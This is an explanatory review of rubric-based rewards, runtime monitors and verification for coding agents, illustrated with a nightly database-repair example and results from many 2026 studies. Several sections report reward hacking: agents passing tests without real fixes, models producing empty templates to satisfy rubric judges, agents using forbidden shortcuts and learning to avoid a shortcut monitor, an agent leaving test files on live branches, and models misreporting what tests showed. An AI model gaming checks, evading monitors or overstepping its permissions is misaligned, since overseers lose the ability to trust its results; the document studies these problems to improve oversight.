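A small model (1.7 billion parameters) was trained on about 79,000 general-knowledge questions and tested on 9,000 others. The table gives the share of questions for which one of the first three documents contained the answer, and the share of training groups in which the runs earned different rewards.

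| Reward | Answer in the first three documents | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting or training | 71.9% | – |
| All or nothing, on whether the search found the answer | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded automatic score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded automatic score and rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The agent learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward and did about as well as a model given only a few examples of rewriting (67.9%). The graded score gave it far more to learn from, yet its rewritten queries were no better than the original questions. Adding the rubric raised the result by two points but barely changed the number of useful groups, so the rubric seems to have helped by rewarding better things, not just by separating more runs. Varying the rubric's share of the reward between 15% and 45% made little difference.

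The comparison with the all-or-nothing reward isn't quite fair, because the researchers replaced useless groups with new ones only for the graded rewards. The comparison between the two graded rewards doesn't have this problem, although each result comes from a single training run. The agent writes only one query per question, so the experiment can't show how the method would work on a long task.

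### Whether experts need to write the checks

Scale AI and Surge AI both sell expert-written data, so both gain if people conclude that expert rubrics are worth paying for. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues at Scale describe writing rubrics and rewards for business customers, and the report on the 3,000 tasks invites readers to ask about the dataset. Vanguard has no such product, but its experiment didn't compare the expert's rubric with one written by a non-expert or a model.

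Surge AI's other result has the same gap. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 prompts, and its score on AdvancedIF, an independent instruction-following benchmark, rose by 8.4 points. They compare this with a 6.7-point rise in earlier work that used model-written rubrics, but that work also used a different model and training method. They call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled", and they trained their own model only once.

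The most direct evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who also work at Scale. They trained copies of one model on the same set of about 3,500 medical prompts, using a different reward for each copy, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
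| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics beat those a model wrote unaided, but not those a model wrote when given a good answer. The test should have favoured the physicians, because HealthBench also uses their rubrics for scoring. A difference of one point on 1,000 prompts may well be chance. Still, the result suggests that including an expert's knowledge in a rubric matters more than having an expert write it. That would fit *RubricBench*, where models wrote much worse rubrics than people when given only the user's request.

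A reference answer to a medical question contains most of what a good reply should say, but a reference repair for the nightly job shows only one of many possible methods. A model that wrote checks from that repair might well require the same method. The engineers' verdicts on a dozen attempts, with their reasons, would probably be a better starting point, but none of these experiments tried that.

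To find out what expert authorship adds to agent training, researchers would have to vary who writes the checks while keeping the tasks, starting model, judge model, number of checks and amount of training the same. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs with the same reward can end with different scores.

| Train one agent on | Train the other on | What a difference would show |
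|---|---|---|
| Expert-written checks | A judge's overall score | Whether separate checks help |
| Expert-written checks | Checks a model wrote unaided | Whether the expert's involvement helps |
| Expert-written checks | Checks a model wrote from experts' verdicts and reasons | Whether experts need to write the checks themselves |
| Expert-written checks | More tasks with model-written checks, for the same total cost | Whether writing checks is a good use of experts' time |

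Experts who haven't seen any of the checks should grade the finished work, because grading it with the expert rubric would give an unfair advantage to the agent trained on that rubric. The graders should also record which methods each agent uses, because an agent could produce good repairs and still have learned to start every one with a profiler.

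## Applying checks while a coding agent works

The engineer measured her checks on finished runs, but some of them, such as the ban on changing the live database, are more useful while the agent is still working.

A check applied during a run can use only what the agent has done so far. An agent that has read files for twelve steps and changed nothing may be lost, or it may be two steps from finding a faulty date condition, and the log looks much the same either way. Sound exploration can also look like a mistake. When an agent undoes a recent edit on a copy of the database to test a suspicion, a check applied at that moment finds a change with no evidence to support it.

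The verdict also changes the rest of the run, because the agent reads it. If the message is "Run a profiler first", the agent will probably comply, and the engineer is again requiring a particular method, as her old route check did. The message "Nothing in the log shows that this change will save time" lets the agent choose the method. Because the check changes the runs, she can no longer judge whether it helps from the error rates on her finished runs. She has to run the agent on the same tasks several times with the check and several times without it, and compare how many tasks succeed and fail.

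### When to check and how to respond

A check can run as early as just before an action takes effect. It can also wait for a milestone, such as the first full test of the repaired job, or until the agent claims to be finished, when most result checks can be decided. *AgentTether* (2026), a system for supervising agents, runs checks between a tool finishing and the agent receiving its result, and between the agent writing a message and the system accepting it. Checking messages catches an agent that is about to stop too early.

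The possible responses range, as *Wink* (2026) puts it, from soft guidance to hard constraints.

| Response | Example from the nightly job | Cost if the check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | The agent runs the same query for the fourth time | A wasted step, or bad advice that the agent follows |
| Ask for evidence | The agent hands over a new index without testing whether it saves time | A few steps spent proving what the log already showed |
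| Block the action | The agent tries to write to the live sales table | Sound work stops until somebody lifts the block |
| Call a person | The repair needs a restart of the live database | Somebody gets out of bed for nothing |

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a coding agent to ask a person for missing information or permission. It is meant to step in only when that should improve the agent's chance of finishing the task, so it should leave many small mistakes alone. *Learn then Bet* (2026) lets the user set an error budget to balance needless interventions against missed failures. Its monitor saved about a third of a small coding agent's tokens on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%.

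### Actions with a known correct form

Blocking an action is easiest to justify when someone can say in advance what a correct action looks like. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi does this for shell commands by testing whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program accepts the options given. He tried these tests on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, with four fifths of the commands deliberately broken.

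Althoubi's verifier caught 95.8% of errors using three tests together, but it also flagged 10.0% of valid commands. All of these false alarms came from the test of options, which relies on an incomplete list extracted from each program's help text. The other two tests caught half of the errors with no false alarms. He therefore blocks a command that fails either of those two tests and only warns if it fails just the options test.

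He also has the verifier abstain on one ambiguous type of option. This cut the false alarm rate to 7.0%, and the verifier missed no more errors than before, although none of the broken commands contained that type of option. Even at 7.0%, a run of 40 correct commands would trigger about three false alarms, which is tolerable if the verifier only issues warnings but far too many if it blocks commands.

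A coding agent's edit can land in the wrong place without an error message. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. When a file had shifted by a single line, edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace failed if the quotation didn't match, so the agent could try again. Althoubi's own tool requires a clear match and made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a tool that accepts approximate matches.

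These checks show only that an action is well formed, and a valid command can still delete the wrong table. The errors were also synthetic. The 51 real commands and edits that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were all valid, so they can't show how many real errors the checks would catch.

### A monitor that follows the phases of work

A program can look for signs that a coding agent is in trouble, even though nobody can specify the right next step in a diagnosis. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that assigns each action to a phase of work: finding the relevant code, reproducing the fault, editing, or validating the repair. It also records the run as a graph, in which repeated actions appear as loops.

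LivePlan looks for ten patterns before each action takes effect. It blocks the agent if it edits before looking for the fault, finishes without an edit, finishes without validating the edit, or keeps repeating the same actions or reasoning. It only warns the agent about returning to an earlier action or spending more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, because a long search may be necessary. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. When a rule fires, a stronger model writes the advice, but at most once every five steps. Otherwise the agent gets a stock message.

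The table shows the percentage of Python tasks solved on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules with stock messages | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

The rules with stock messages added little, so much of the gain depends on a stronger model's advice. The rules helped mainly by limiting when the agent received that advice. Across the three models, agents advised on a fixed schedule solved 99 tasks that the unmonitored agent had failed, but failed 44 that it had solved. With LivePlan, they solved 92 and failed 11. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since two unmonitored runs gave different outcomes on 12% to 20% of tasks. On tasks where those two runs agreed, LivePlan's gains were about 60% as large.

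In one of the lost tasks, LivePlan flagged a long search at step 14, and the adviser told the agent to start editing. The suggested changes were correct, but the agent later undid one of them and submitted a partial repair. In the run without the monitor, the agent searched until step 24 and then solved the task.

Losses like this matter more for a good agent. If an agent solves a share $g$ of tasks alone, and a monitor rescues a share $r$ of its failures and spoils a share $b$ of its successes, the success rate changes by

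$$(1-g)\,r - g\,b.$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the monitor raises the success rate by 15 percentage points for an agent that solves 20% of tasks, but doesn't change it for one that solves 80%. The best models now solve about 80% of SWE-Bench Pro, far more than the agents in this study.

LivePlan's rules are also route checks, and one of them is risky because it blocks an agent from finishing without an edit. It would block an agent that correctly found that a bug was already fixed, as in the tasks of Gloaguen and colleagues. This harm can't show up in the benchmarks because all their tasks need an edit. On the nightly job, the same rule would block an agent that correctly blamed the network drive.

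### A judge model in place of fixed rules

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, object that somebody has to adjust LivePlan's mapping of actions to phases for every new agent, because agents have different tools. They also found that rules about action patterns miss reasoning errors. In a preliminary test, an agent with LivePlan failed 152 of 300 tasks, and in 35 of those no rule fired. The agent had repaired the wrong code, got the logic wrong or left the repair incomplete.

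Cadence has a judge model read the recent steps and the next proposed action. If the agent is broadly on track, the action goes ahead and the judge adds advice. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action and the agent tries again. The judge first checks the agent after five steps. Each time it lets an action through, the interval grows by two steps, up to 20, and each discarded action resets it to five.

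Wang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite with two agents, one limited to shell commands and one with 11 structured tools. These are the percentages of tasks solved.

| Monitor | Shell commands | Structured tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 24.0 |
| LivePlan | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| Advice every five steps | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| Cadence | 42.3 | 39.7 |

The results fit the objection. LivePlan fell furthest behind with the shell agent, whose free-form commands are harder to sort into phases. With structured tools, its 4.3-point deficit could be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.12). But the judge, GPT-5.2, is also much stronger than the agents' model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the shell agent used GPT-5-mini instead, Cadence added only 4.7 points.

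The changing interval mainly saves tokens. With inspections every three steps, the shell agent solved 45.7% of tasks, not significantly different from 42.3% with the changing interval, and used 15% more tokens. Letting Cadence choose between advising the agent and discarding its action mattered more, since success fell to 35.0% when Cadence could only advise and to 38.0% when it always discarded the action.

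A judge that works with any agent has to understand the repair, but this one misdiagnosed the fault or gave poor guidance in about half of 284 failed runs. In another 39.4% of those runs, the guidance was good but the agent carried out only part of it.

### Verification that disrupts the work

Checking can make an agent solve fewer tasks even without a wrong verdict. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers that compare several possible next actions and pick one. The agent's model, MiniMax-M2.7, solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks alone, and about as many (76.2%) when the software sampled three possible actions at every step without telling the agent. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and asked for varied ones, it solved only 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five.

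Those runs were shorter, and they differed most from ordinary runs early on, when the agent would normally move from exploring the code to editing it. The researchers think having to produce alternatives interfered with that work. The engineer might cause the same problem by making her agent justify every step.

They also varied when the verifier acted. Comparing alternatives only as the agent was finishing, at 4% of steps, gave 76.6%, while comparing them every five steps gave 75.0%. These figures each come from a single run of the benchmark, so differences of about one point mean little, but the drop of five or six points is less likely to be noise. They also trained a small model to choose when to compare alternatives, which reached 77.2% at a total cost 9% higher than that of the agent alone.

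### Who should recheck the work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 designs for prompting or performing verification, using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop.) The table gives the range of average gains for each group of designs, in percentage points.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
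|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| The agent rechecks its work when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 |
| A separate model reviews the finished work | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

A reminder right after each edit worked about as well as one a few turns later. Timing mattered more when the agent tried to finish. Refusing its first attempt added 2.1 and 4.1 points on the two benchmarks, and 6.0 and 6.2 points when the refusal came early enough to leave time for repairs. But designs that refused completion cost 48% to 76% more than the agent alone, while a separate reviewer added at most 25% to the cost.

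The reviewer starts without the agent's conversation and can run its own tests, but it can't change the work. On one task, an agent had tested its search pattern and reported success. The reviewer tried a line with the date before the network address, the pattern failed, and the agent fixed it. Reading the agent's whole trajectory didn't consistently improve reviews. The same inexpensive model reviewed every agent, so the study can't separate the benefit of starting fresh from that of using a different model.

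Rechecking can also damage good work. One agent, asked to check a deployment again, pushed test files to the live branches, left them there and failed the task. An agent that rechecks the nightly job could similarly leave behind a copy of the customer table, so the search for such copies has to come after the last recheck.

### Choosing checks for the nightly job

The engineer can decide when to apply each check by asking how early its result is reliable and whether anyone could undo the damage if she waited.

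| Kind of check | When to apply it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on damage that nobody can undo, such as changing live sales records | Before the action | Block, or give the agent no permission to write there |
| Evidence requirement | When the agent hands over its repair | Ask for the missing evidence |
| Result, such as the two-hour limit | When the agent claims to be finished | Return the failed result to the agent |
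| Prohibition on leaving something behind, such as customer data | After the last recheck | Send the agent back to remove it |
| Sign of trouble, such as a long search | During the run | Warn at most |

The evidence requirement applies only at the handover so that the agent can experiment on a copy of the database until then. A long search triggers only a warning because no one has agreed how long it should take.

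A separate reviewer could apply the evidence requirement and check the closing message, although the reviewers in the study worked without expert-written checks. The engineer can first log the verdicts without acting on them to see how often each check would have interrupted a good run. To learn whether the interruptions help, she still has to turn the checks on and compare the results with those from runs where they were off.

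## What passing the checks leaves unproven, and when to revise them

A repair of the nightly job can pass all eight of the engineer's checks and still be bad. The remedy depends on why the checks missed the fault. A useful clue is the gap between the share of runs the rubric passes and the share experts accept when they judge the same runs without seeing the rubric's results.

| Cause of the false assurance | Example from the nightly job | How it shows |
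|---|---|---|
| The checks omit something | The repaired job crashes on the last day of the month, which nobody tested | A gap exists from the start and stays about the same |
| The agent has learned to satisfy the wording | The closing message is so vague that the log supports all of it | The gap grows during training |
| The expert's standard is wrong or out of date | The engineers trust timing logs that leave out the time spent waiting for other jobs | There is no gap, because the experts make the same mistake. Only later results or outsiders reveal it |

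The causes can combine when an agent learns during training to exploit an omission in the checks, as in the example where the agent made the job faster by skipping late uploads.

### What a passing check established

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined what passing tests had shown in 118 attempts by two coding models at 31 software repairs. The clearest case comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to repair an output object whose flush command did nothing. Programs often hold output and send it in batches, and flushing sends whatever is waiting.

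The project's test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying stream was ever flushed. One model, Qwen3-Coder, made the object flush after every write, which was enough to pass the test but left the flush command broken. When Gao cleared the record after the first write, so that only the flush command could satisfy the test, the repair failed. It also caused an error with output objects that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. The other model, Devstral, repaired the command itself and passed all of these tests.

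In another Django task, the model fixed how records sort by their primary key, and the fix passed all six final checks. But the model had also deleted part of a neighbouring calculation, so related records no longer sorted in their documented order. Restoring the deleted part fixed that order but brought back the original bug.

A check's result can also depend on what ran before it. Gao tested a version of the compression library zstd that was supposed to unpack an empty file without requesting any memory. It requested none if the program had already unpacked something, but it requested four bytes on first use. The engineer's two-hour limit has a similar weakness, because databases keep recently read data in memory. A timing test that follows another test may therefore finish much sooner than the real job at three in the morning.

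Gao chose tasks where such faults were likely and designed several of the tests after seeing the repairs, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Django's existing tests also catch the sorting fault, so running the full set is an obvious first precaution.

A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, too. Gao gave two models the records of 16 tests and asked what the tests established. All 122 verdicts the models gave were right, but 16 of the answers misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the tests had shown.

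Checks can miss problems in how the agent got its answer. In August 2026, Scale Labs reported on 16 agent systems that reviewed 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of their correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had prohibited, and a check on the verdict alone would pass them all.

### Reviewing work that has already passed

A person who reads the repair before the shop installs it might catch what the checks omit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them despite a planted fault. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

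Participants failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply trusted the passing checks, though. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
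| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest loss came from reviews that were too general. In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

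People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Having just seen a failure may also help people fix hidden faults, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

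The tasks were short and low-stakes, and a colleague who knows the nightly job would probably do better. Still, a reviewer needs to know what the checks did not test. The engineer could attach a note to each passing repair, such as "Tested on one Tuesday's sales, with no late uploads, soon after another test." Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools highlight untested requirements in a similar way, but they didn't test whether this helps.

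### How a score can rise while quality falls

A run's score combines the quality of the work with whatever the checks credit by mistake:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{overrating}.$$

Training rewards any increase in the score, whether it comes from better work or from behaviour that the checks overrate. At first, better work is often the easiest way to raise the score, so quality rises too. Once the agent has made the easy improvements, it may gain more from the overrated behaviour, and quality falls if that behaviour replaces real work. For example, a vague closing message is easier to support than a precise one but much less useful to the staff who maintain the job.

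Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this at Scale AI in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini to grade answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, the models answered a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. They didn't use the stronger judge for training because it costs 20 times as much.

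On the medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied checks on structure but contained little information.

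The stronger judge can also be wrong. But if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have risen with the other score. The researchers acknowledge that its errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the empty templates are useful evidence that quality did fall.

To fix this, they leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that passing any one check is not rewarded every time. GRPO compares the answers in a group with each other, so all of them are scored on the same remaining checks. The table gives the largest model's peak score from the stronger judge and its average score over the last 200 of 600 steps.

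| Checks left out | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping checks slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the checks left out, the score on the science questions still fell by 16.4 points. Giving more weight to the checks that best separate good answers from bad did worse than changing nothing (27.0% late in training on the medical questions). Yang and colleagues think this method may put the most pressure on the checks the model is learning to exploit.

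Duplicate checks weaken the remedy of randomly leaving checks out. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar checks together worked better for every model size. This matters especially for model-written rubrics, which often contain redundant or closely related checks, according to Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*.

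The best scores in the table differ much less than the scores from late in training. A team that measures quality independently during training could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping the best version of the agent. Randomly dropping the ban on leaving customer data behind seems a poor idea, because on some steps an agent that broke it would not be penalized. The experiment covered written answers, with one training run per condition, so nobody knows how well the method works for agents.

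A stronger judge fixes only the first of two problems that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes. The first is that the training judge marks a check as passed when better judges would mark it as failed. The second is that the rubric itself is inadequate, so that even strong judges who use it prefer answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall.

### Shortcuts in coding tasks

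Coding agents can exploit tests as well as rubrics. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes this happening in software repair tasks. The team had removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but some agents still found shortcuts, such as looking up a published solution. Runs that used shortcuts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training on test results alone would encourage agents to take them.

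The team added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and lowers the reward when it finds a known kind of shortcut. The table gives averages over three software-repair benchmarks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total alone favours the agent trained without the monitor. But the monitor was also used to count honest passes, and the second agent had learned during training to avoid setting it off. Any shortcuts the monitor can't recognise would count as honest passes, so 60.5% may be too high.

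For web pages, the team first used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. The agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that clicks through the page, fills in its forms and scores what happens. Because this judge had better evidence, code length stayed stable and the agent did better on test tasks. The engineer can check the closing message in the same way, by running the repaired job and comparing the result with the agent's claims.

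### Watching the gap

To notice these problems, the engineer should periodically have the current agent attempt tasks kept out of training, and ask expert colleagues who haven't seen the rubric's verdicts to judge the results. A fixed set of old runs can show whether a revised rubric still gives the right verdicts on familiar work, but it won't contain shortcuts the agent has learned since those runs.

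In an invented example, they judge 40 runs at each of three points.

| Point in training | Rubric passes | Experts accept | Rubric passes, experts reject | Rubric fails, experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Halfway | 24 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| End | 31 | 21 | 11 | 1 |

In the second half of training, the number of runs that passed the rubric rose by seven, but the experts saw no improvement. At the end, 11 of the runs that passed, over a third, were bad. The shop should stop training, go back to the halfway version of the agent, and find out what those 11 runs have in common.

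Recording the last two columns separately is useful because opposite errors can cancel out in the totals. At the start, the totals differ by only one run, even though the rubric gave the wrong result for five.

### Adding, rewriting and retiring checks

The experts' reasons for rejecting a run show what to change. If no check covers the reason, the rubric is missing a check. If a check covers it but the run passed anyway, the engineer should look at the check's wording, the judge and the evidence the judge received. Another check on the same subject would probably fail in the same way.

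An omission doesn't always need a new check either. The engineer's rubric already requires every table to have the same contents. When a repair crashes on the last day of the month, she only has to apply that check to more days, including a month-end and a day with late uploads. Requiring the agent to test month-ends would add another route check.

She should also look at checks that never change a result. A check that every run passes has no effect in GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every reward in the group. But it may still be preventing a harmful behaviour that could return without it. She can remove the check if another one covers the same harm or the harm is no longer possible, for example because the agent has lost permission to write to the live database.

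If every run fails a check, the check itself may be faulty. In *The Verification Horizon*, unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the repair tasks a model never solved than among those it usually solved.

Each revision changes what a score means, so the shop has to keep the old trajectories and end states and score them again. Suppose June's agent passed 50% of its runs under the old rubric and September's passes 60% under the new one. If 58% of June's runs pass under the new rubric, most of the apparent progress came from loosening a check. Some old runs will lack the evidence for a new check, such as a measurement of the delay at the tills, and the shop has to mark those "cannot tell". It also has to rescore the runs it kept as training examples, since some may now fail.

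Once the engineer has used a set of judged runs to revise the rubric, those runs can no longer give an independent estimate of the rubric's errors. She needs new runs for the next comparison.

### Automatic revision and the latest failure

Reading trajectories takes a lot of expert time, but models can do some of the reading. After each stretch of training, the Qwen Team has an agent look for new shortcuts in a sample of recent trajectories, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team then updates the monitor to include shortcuts that recur. DRACO goes further and derives new rubrics from trajectories.

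A model can read far more runs than the engineer can, and it may spot a new shortcut within hours. But the record of a run leaves out some of what matters, such as that the finance team accepts rounding differences or that staff will look for an archive table on Monday. If most successful runs start with a profiler, a model may also infer that good runs need one. A reviewer that mostly reads passing or suspicious runs will seldom see a good repair that the checks rejected.

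So the model should only propose changes, with examples. The engineer should decide whether the behaviour does any harm and test each change on repairs that experts have accepted.

Experts can also overreact to failures. If they add a check after every incident, the rubric may contain forty checks after a year, many of which guard against something that happened once. Each new check adds false rejections and makes the rubric harder to apply.

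The Qwen Team had this problem with its fourth kind of task, in which an agent writes a whole program from a description. Another agent evaluates the program, and the team revised this evaluator's instructions whenever it kept making the same mistake. For example, the evaluator had been reading code without running it, and sometimes repaired the program before judging it. The team measured how often the evaluator, given up to four programs, picked the one that did best on the original project's tests. Over four versions of the instructions, this rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures, and accuracy dropped to 59.6%. These figures come from one model, and a more capable one might handle longer instructions.

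To avoid overreacting to the latest failure, the engineer can wait until a fault recurs before adding a check for it, unless a single occurrence would do serious damage. She can also record a new check's results for a few weeks without letting them affect the reward.

### Methods the experts don't recognise

Comparing the rubric with expert verdicts can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. Suppose an agent stops rebuilding the tables every night and has the database update them after each sale. The redesign needs twelve changes that save time only when made together, so it fails the check that requires evidence for each change. The engineers reject it too because they have never seen the job done this way, so the comparison shows no gap between the rubric and their verdicts.

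Giving experts another verdict, "I don't understand this", helps. When they use it, somebody can test the method. The shop could run the redesigned job alongside the old one on a copy of the database for a month and compare the tables every morning. An engineer who has built such a system elsewhere could also say in an hour whether the idea is sound and what usually goes wrong with it.

The experts also have to revise their standard if they were wrong. If the redesign works, the evidence requirement should apply to groups of changes that depend on each other. Otherwise, training will keep steering the agent back to the methods the engineers already knew.

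### Judgement that experts can't put into words

Experts can often recognise quality that they can't turn into a check. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of a web page whose animations feel natural. Similarly, a software repair that only hides the symptoms of a fault can pass the same tests as one that removes the cause.

One way to use this kind of judgement is to learn from people's reactions. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 recorded sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A model labelled each of the engineers' messages as approving, disapproving or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% were disapproving and only 3.5% were approving, because satisfied people usually just move on to the next request. The team trained one agent to imitate all the assistant's work and another to favour work that had drawn approval and avoid work that had drawn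 complaints. The agent trained on reactions solved 28.1% of an internal set of software tasks, compared with 14.8% for the agent that imitated everything.

Users' complaints can be unfair, so the labelling model also recorded whether each one was reasonable. Users also react only to what they can see. For example, none of the store managers would complain about an index that slows down the tills, because they never see the tills and the nightly job together.

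Another way is to show experts two whole results and ask which they prefer. Two repairs to the nightly job might both pass every check while one is much easier to understand. An engineer can see this in a few minutes, even if she couldn't define "easy to understand" in a way that a judge model would apply reliably.

Weak evidence suggests that an overall judgement contains more than a count of passed checks. The Qwen Team's evaluator gave each program an overall score as well as the share of checks it passed. The team says the overall score matched the projects' tests much better, but with the instructions it finally chose, the correlation was 0.60 for the overall score and 0.56 for the checks. With each of the first three versions of the instructions, the checks matched the tests better than the overall score did.

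### Results that arrive later

Nobody can tell on the day of the repair whether the job will still be fast when the sales table has doubled in size, or whether the next person to edit the code will understand it. Later results can show mistakes in the experts' judgment as well as in the rubric. For example, if repairs that the engineers rated highly keep breaking within six months, something is wrong with their standard.

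Delayed results are hard to interpret, though. The job may slow down because sales grew, or because somebody else changed the database. The shop also sees results only for repairs it installed. If the rubric wrongly rejects a method, nobody installs it, and the shop never finds out that it would have worked. The engineer can check for this by running a few rejected repairs on a copy of the database, where a bad one does no harm.

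### Choosing other evidence

Checks are most useful for conditions that experts can state and that recur. The table lists alternatives for cases where checks are weak.

| Situation | Better evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can recognise quality but can't define it | Experts compare whole results without knowing which agent produced them | Polished work can look better than it is |
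| The experts' own standard is in doubt | Delayed outcomes, including those of some rejected work | It takes months, and other causes interfere |
| The method is unfamiliar, or an important check ended in "cannot tell" | An expert reviews the run and tests the part in question | It takes expert time, and a quick review misses a lot |
| A mistake would be serious and nobody could undo it | A person approves the action before the agent takes it | People who approve many sound actions may stop looking closely |

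The eight checks can be enough for most repairs to the nightly job. The engineers could spend an hour each month comparing pairs of passing repairs, and re-examine the repairs they installed after six months. An agent's request to change the live sales records should always go to a person, along with a list of what the checks have not tested.
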